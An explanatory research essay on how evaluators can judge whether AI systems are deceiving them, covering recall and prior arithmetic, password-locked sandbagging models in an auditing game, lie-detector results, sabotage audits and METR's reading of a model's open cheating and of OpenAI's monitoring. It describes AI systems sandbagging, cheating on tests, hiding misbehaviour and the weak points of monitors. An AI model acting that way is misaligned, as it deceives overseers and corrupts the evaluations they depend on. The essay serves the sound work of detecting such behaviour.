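Evaluators should clear a system only when the probability of deception is below a threshold, t, which depends on the stakes. If clearing a deceptive system would do 1,000 times as much harm as needlessly delaying an honest one, t is about 0.1%. If it would do 20 times as much harm, t is about 5%.

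The prior is harder to settle because there are few confirmed cases. METR found no severe natural sandbagging when it built MALT, but the searches could have missed subtle cases. One careful reader might start with a prior of 1% and another with 50%, and the same clean audit could satisfy the first but not the second. Proving a recall of 99% is also difficult because it requires catching about 300 known deceptions without a miss.

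A second audit can help if it misses different things. If two independent audits with 91% recall each found nothing, they would reduce a 10% prior to 0.1%. Running the same detector twice on the same transcript would help much less, because it would tend to make the same mistake again.

The false-positive rate in this calculation applies to the whole audit. If a detector wrongly flagged 5% of honest transcripts and nobody checked the flags, an honest system would almost never complete 1,000 attempts without being flagged. A clean audit therefore has to mean that reviewers confirmed none of the flags.

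Catching a deception also has wider consequences than catching an incidental cheat. Evaluators can mark an incidental cheat as a failure and keep the rest of the score. In the example with r = 0.9, an accusation raises the probability that the system is deceptive from 10% to 67%. Anyone who wants to rely on the system's other attempts has to start from 67%.

### When many cheats share one exploit

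A detector doesn't miss incidental cheats at a stable rate if the cheats are copies of one another. Suppose all 50 cheated passes use the same exploit, and the detector recognises nine exploits in ten. It will usually catch all 50, but one time in ten it will miss them all, leaving the score five points too high.

The average error is still half a point, but subtracting half a point now always gives the wrong score. It is half a point too low when the detector recognises the exploit and 4.5 points too high when it does not. If there are five exploits with ten cheats each, the detector has a 41% chance of missing at least one exploit, and each one it misses adds a full point to the score.

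Incidental gaming can therefore determine an evaluation's conclusion without any intent to deceive. This is most likely when a score is close to a threshold and one loophole works on many tasks. Greenblatt described one such loophole, a universal cheat for a hacking benchmark, whose effect would not average out over more attempts.

An exploit is easier to find when the agent repeats it. If 50 of 1,000 transcripts contain it, reviewers who read 60 at random have about a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, and one sighting is enough to let them search for the rest. A sample of that size has a 6% chance of including a deceptive act that appears in only one transcript. Each use of an exploit adds to the damage but also gives reviewers another chance to notice it, while an agent that misleads evaluators once, on the task that decides the conclusion, can do all its damage in a single transcript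 that reviewers may never read.

### When deception takes many acts

One deceptive act is often not enough. A system that could honestly pass 60 of 100 tasks has to fail 20 on purpose to look as if it can pass only 40. Even hiding a single ability may take repeated acts if evaluators test it several times, because one success would reveal it.

If there are n deceptive acts and the detector catches each independently with probability r, the chance of catching at least one is

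1 − (1 − r)ⁿ.

With 20 acts and a recall of only 20%, this comes to 98.8%. The chance of catching every act is

rⁿ,

which is only 12% for 20 acts even at a recall of 90%. The same detector can look excellent by one formula and hopeless by the other, so evaluators need to know which question they are asking.

| Question | Formula | 20 acts, recall 20% | 20 acts, recall 90% |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Will the evaluators find out that the system deceives them? | 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ | 98.8% | nearly 100% |
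| Will they find every deceptive act? | rⁿ | nearly 0% | 12% |
| What share of the acts will remain in the score, on average? | 1 − r | 80% | 10% |

Evaluators need to find only one act of cheating if they would then reject the whole result. They need to find every act if each one does separate harm, for example if each of the 20 tasks tests a different dangerous ability and they intend to keep using the other results.

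A detector needs much lower recall to determine whether a system deceives at all when the deception involves many acts. To reduce a 10% prior probability of deception to 0.1%, the detector needs a recall of 99.1% if there is one act, 61% on each act if there are five, and 21% if there are 20. A mediocre detector can therefore be useful against a deception that has to be repeated across a whole test suite.

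The 98.8% figure assumes that catches are independent. If all 20 acts look alike to the detector, it may catch all of them or none, in which case the chance of catching any falls to 20%. The calculation also assumes that reviewers can confirm a correct flag. If the detector wrongly flags 5% of honest transcripts, then over 100 tasks it would raise about five flags for an honest system and eight for the sandbagger. An honest system would get eight or more about 13% of the time, so the number of flags alone is weak evidence of sandbagging. Reviewers have to decide whether the agent failed on purpose in each flagged transcript, and a deliberate mistake may look just like an ordinary one.

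A system that chooses when to deceive could also face a lower recall than the published average. Imagine a detector that catches 95% of deceptions on nine tenths of the tasks and 45% on the rest, for an average recall of 90%. If the deception falls on one of the harder tasks, the probability of deception after a clean audit is 6%, rather than the 1.2% implied by the average recall.

An AI system can exploit a weakness in the detector only if it knows where the weakness is and the weakness affects a task that matters to the conclusion. Evaluators know which tasks matter most and can have several people read every transcript from them. This helps only if people can recognise deliberate underperformance.

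### The sandbagging auditing games

Taylor, Black and colleagues tested this directly in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025). Researchers from AISI, the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic set up a contest between two teams of three or four people. The red team prepared five models, and the blue team had to work out which were sandbagging and on which tests.

Two of the models, code-named Cedar and Oak, were sandbaggers. The red team had trained them to perform worse unless their input contained a trigger that worked like a password. Giving a model its password showed that it had the hidden ability, and the rules required the password to raise the model's score by at least 10 percentage points on at least one test. Cedar underperformed on many of the tests, while Oak did so only on hacking puzzles.

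The other three models were benign. The rules allowed them harmless quirks, such as switching languages while reasoning, but they could not score more than five points below the original models. Including them let the researchers see how often the blue team falsely accused a model.

The tests covered general reasoning, programming, hacking, advanced science questions and noughts and crosses. In the first phase of the main game, the blue team had 160 person-hours, or 32 hours per model. It could read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes, which are simple classifiers trained to recognise signs of deception in a model's internal activity. For comparison, it also had a weaker model it knew to be benign. In the second phase, it had another 80 person-hours and could train the models.

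The blue team estimated the probability that each model was sandbagging. To win, it had to assign at least 90% to both sandbaggers and at most 50% to each of the three benign models, and support its accusations with understandable evidence.

| Model | What it really did | Blue team's probability, phase one | Phase two |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Cedar | Underperformed on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Underperformed on hacking puzzles | 93% | 49% |
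| Baobab | Benign | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Benign | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign | 95% | 95% |

In the first phase, the blue team classified only Oak correctly. It falsely accused all three benign models and cleared Cedar, a sandbagger, which its report recommended as the only model fit to deploy. In the second phase, it identified Cedar as a sandbagger and cleared Maple, but it wrongly reversed its verdict on Oak, so it finished with two of five correct.

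The probabilities probably overstate the team's confidence, since it could win only by assigning sandbaggers a probability of at least 90%, but the classifications are still poor. In the second phase, the team caught one of two sandbaggers and accused two of three benign models. If those rates held in general, clearing a model would raise a 10% probability that it was sandbagging to 14%. Clearing a model lowers that probability only when a detector accuses sandbaggers more often than benign models.

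Five models are far too few to establish those rates, as Taylor and colleagues acknowledge. Catching one sandbagger out of two is consistent with a recall anywhere from about 1% to 99%. Three false accusations out of three would put the false-positive rate above roughly a third if the cases were independent. But one team judged all three models, and the red team had designed the game to provoke mistakes.

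The blue team did better in an easier trial game. In 40 person-hours, the team identified one of two sandbaggers from its transcripts, became moderately suspicious of the other and falsely accused none of the benign models. Those sandbaggers sometimes made obviously intentional mistakes, and the benign models had no distracting quirks. Reading transcripts can therefore catch crude sandbagging, but success in such cases is little evidence that it would catch more careful sandbagging.

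### Why the blue team went wrong

In the main game, the blue team found nothing suspicious in Cedar's transcripts. Cedar's wrong answers resembled the honest errors of a weaker model. Reading more transcripts would probably not have helped, because they contained no evidence that the errors were deliberate. This is a serious problem for the calculation in which 20% recall catches at least one of 20 acts. When no individual transcript reveals the deception, recall on each one is close to zero, so a larger number of acts barely raises the chance of catching one.

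Some of the false accusations came from the team's expectations. Yew was a copy of the weak comparison model with inactive layers added, which made it look larger. The team expected better performance from a model of that size, so they became suspicious of ordinary incompetence, such as repeating commands that had already failed.

The probes did better, giving Cedar clearly higher deception scores on many tests. But they also reacted to harmless quirks in Baobab and failed on Oak, and the blue team could not work out what they measured. The team therefore gave them little weight, although relying on them would have improved its verdict on Cedar. A detector's practical recall depends on whether evaluators have enough reason to act on its warnings.

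Training was the most effective method. The team trained a model repeatedly on one correct answer to a test question and measured how much its score on the whole test improved. Cedar's scores rose sharply, which exposed it as a sandbagger. The team ran out of time to try this on the hacking puzzles, but a later analysis showed that it would have raised Oak's score there by about 35 points. With more time, the team would probably have caught both.

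It would still have risked false accusations. The same training raised Baobab's score on the science questions by 10 points and the comparison model's score on part of the reasoning test by as much. Honest models may also have abilities that ordinary prompts don't bring out. The size of an improvement can also mislead. Oak's 35-point gain was far larger than the 13 points its password added.

This hardly matters to an evaluator who only wants to know what a model can do. Training on one correct example restored the full performance of both sandbaggers, so the evaluator could measure their ability without first proving deception. That removes the need for 99% recall wherever the method works. AISI's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* argues that detection still matters because sandbagging on a test may be a sign of other deceptive behaviour. A corrected capability score would not show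 whether the model could be trusted elsewhere.

The method also has limits as a measure of ability. It requires permission to train the model, which outside evaluators often lack, and correct examples of the task, which may not exist for open-ended work such as research. Training on other tests did not restore Oak's hidden ability. Models with a password may also respond to training more readily than a system that sandbags for a goal of its own.

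Taylor and Bloom, two of the researchers, give several reasons the game may have been unrealistically hard for the blue team. The red team trained the underperformance directly into the models, whereas a real sandbagger might have to reason about when and how to underperform, leaving evidence for a monitor. Cedar and Oak may not have represented themselves as sandbagging, which would make it harder to get them to reveal it. A password-locked model is also much like an honest model that performs better with a different prompt, so the distinction the blue team had to draw was partly artificial. These are good reasons not to apply the score of two out of five to real systems. The game still shows that a model can underperform in ways that a skilled team fails to find in its transcripts.

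### Later tests

No later study has exactly replicated the game. *AuditBench* (2026), a collection of models with hidden behaviours, built for testing audit methods, points out that teams can't repeat a blinded game once they know the answers. It also cites an earlier game in which three of four teams found a model's hidden objective. Those teams did much better, but their game had no benign models, so it did not test whether they would falsely accuse one.

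In the closest follow-up on sandbagging, *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) asked Cedar and Oak whether their training had taught them to underperform strategically on certain evaluations. Both said yes, but so did the unmodified Llama 3.3 70B from which the red team had made them, and its answer was false. It also falsely claimed to underperform on hacking-style tasks with tools, which is what Oak really did. A confession from one of these models is therefore weak evidence of sandbagging.

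Cooney and colleagues doubted that many existing test models believe the opposite of what they say, as a liar must. They trained 13 new models whose written reasoning did show such beliefs. Two of these deliberately underperformed on mathematics questions in English, and they reasoned about doing so on an average of 94% of mathematics questions unlike those in their training. The researchers then tested four lie detectors on the 13 models. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared, and is 0.50 for guessing.

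| Detector | Models instructed to lie | Models trained to lie |
|---|---:|---:|
| Probe trained on honest and dishonest statements | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe on the answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Classifier using answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Model judge reading the reasoning | – | 0.82 |

The judge had an advantage, because the researchers had selected examples where the belief was visible in the reasoning. If each detector's two error rates were equal, a clean result from the judge, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, would reduce a 10% suspicion to 2.4%, while one from the best of the other detectors, at 0.65, would reduce it only to 5.6%. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current lie detectors cannot support confident claims about what a model believes, though they may be useful alongside other methods.

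Their paper also shows how much the meaning of a clean result can depend on a technical detail. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in 2025 that a deception probe, similar to those in the sandbagging game, caught at least 96% of deceptive answers at a 1% false-positive rate. Cooney and colleagues found a discrepancy in the code that set the probe's threshold, and after they corrected it, the probe caught 73%. If the prior probability of deception is 10%, a clean result from the probe would leave a 2.9% probability of deception, compared with about 0.4% under the original figure.

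Much of the work that AI agents do has no correct answer, unlike noughts and crosses or multiple-choice questions. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026) extends the red-team approach to ten new research projects, such as testing whether a model can learn to predict how further training will change behaviour. A red-team researcher ran the projects and sabotaged some of the runs. Auditors then examined single transcripts without knowing whether the run had been sabotaged. As the title indicates, they struggled, and with only one transcript per judgment, they also could not rely on a second deceptive act to expose the first.

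### When visible misbehaviour disappears

METR could not get a usable estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon because the model cheated, but it was somewhat reassured by how openly the model misbehaved. METR reasoned that if OpenAI could detect cheating and attempts to conceal misbehaviour, OpenAI would probably also detect more serious tendencies such as systematic power-seeking or pretending to share its developers' aims. METR credited OpenAI with monitoring its internal use of models extensively, sharing the incidents it found and not training models to make their written reasoning look better.

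METR also warned that it could become more worried if future models showed far fewer signs of misbehaviour, because they might have learned to evade detection. The two statements are consistent, as a simple example shows, even though together they can make it look as if METR would be worried whatever happened.

Suppose evaluators think there is a 60% chance that a new model behaves well, a 30% chance that it misbehaves openly and a 10% chance that it misbehaves but hides it. If they see misbehaviour, they know the model is not hiding everything. If they see none, they can rule out open misbehaviour. The chance of hidden misbehaviour then rises from 10% to 14%, but the overall chance of misbehaviour falls from 40% to 14%, so a clean record is still good news about the model.

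The reassurance is similarly limited because a real model could cheat openly on coding tasks and hide something more serious. Catching the cheating would not show how often the monitoring misses the rest. The incidents at OpenAI are more informative than ordinary cheating because they include attempts to conceal evidence, but they include only the attempts that someone detected. The models that UK AISI caught cheating often neither reasoned about it nor admitted it when asked, so not all the misbehaviour that evaluators have found was overt in the model's own account of its work.

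METR also relied on OpenAI for information about incidents inside the company. OpenAI reviewed and approved METR's post before publication and had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on confidential information. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but it advises readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

The number of detected incidents alone can't show whether a later model has improved. Suppose monitors detect 80 incidents in one model and eight in its successor. If recall, the share of real incidents detected, was 80% both times, real incidents fell from 100 to ten. But if the successor also misbehaved 100 times, recall fell from 80% to 8%. Evaluators can tell which happened only by measuring recall separately for the new model.

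Training can also remove the visible signs without any model planning to evade detection. If a monitor recognises 80 of a model's 100 bad habits and the developer trains those 80 away, the monitor will find nothing, but its recall will be zero because it can't recognise the 20 that remain. This is a reason to value OpenAI's decision not to train against the model's written reasoning, and to ask how a developer made a model cleaner.

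Some current evidence supports METR's more hopeful reading. Rein (2026), in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, observes that current systems still seem relatively bad at concealing their misbehaviour and that recent incidents left a lot of evidence in logs and written reasoning. In one case Rein cites, OpenAI's monitoring flagged an agent within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the run three minutes later. This evidence has a gap, though, because incidents that left no traces would not be included. Rein also warns that records are useful only if agents can't tamper with them, and recommends treating the systems that store and display them as critical to security.

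If the trend described in AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) continues, a record with fewer detected incidents will be weaker evidence of good behaviour than it would have been for an earlier model.

METR argued that ordinary pre-release tests cannot show whether models are merely getting better at evading monitoring, because checking this requires deep access to a developer's internal systems. Outsiders have since had some of that access. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes a three-week test of OpenAI's monitoring by a METR employee and a Redwood Research researcher. They could examine the system's code and the monitors' instructions, and they interviewed about a dozen staff. They found new vulnerabilities in the system as it stood on July 21, 2026, when OpenAI was already working on changes. These findings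 weaken the inference that a system able to catch overt misbehaviour would also catch more serious misbehaviour, though they do not show that GPT-5.6 Sol exploited any of the vulnerabilities.

Rein and Kaufman focused on whether agents could disable or subvert the monitoring and on what share of the agents' activity it covered. Coverage limits recall. If monitors see 95% of an agent's work and deceptive acts are equally likely anywhere in it, even a perfect detector has an overall recall of 95%. With a 10% prior and f = 0.05, a clean record would then leave a 0.6% probability of deception, six times the 0.1% target. The maximum recall is lower still if deceptive acts are more common in the unmonitored work.
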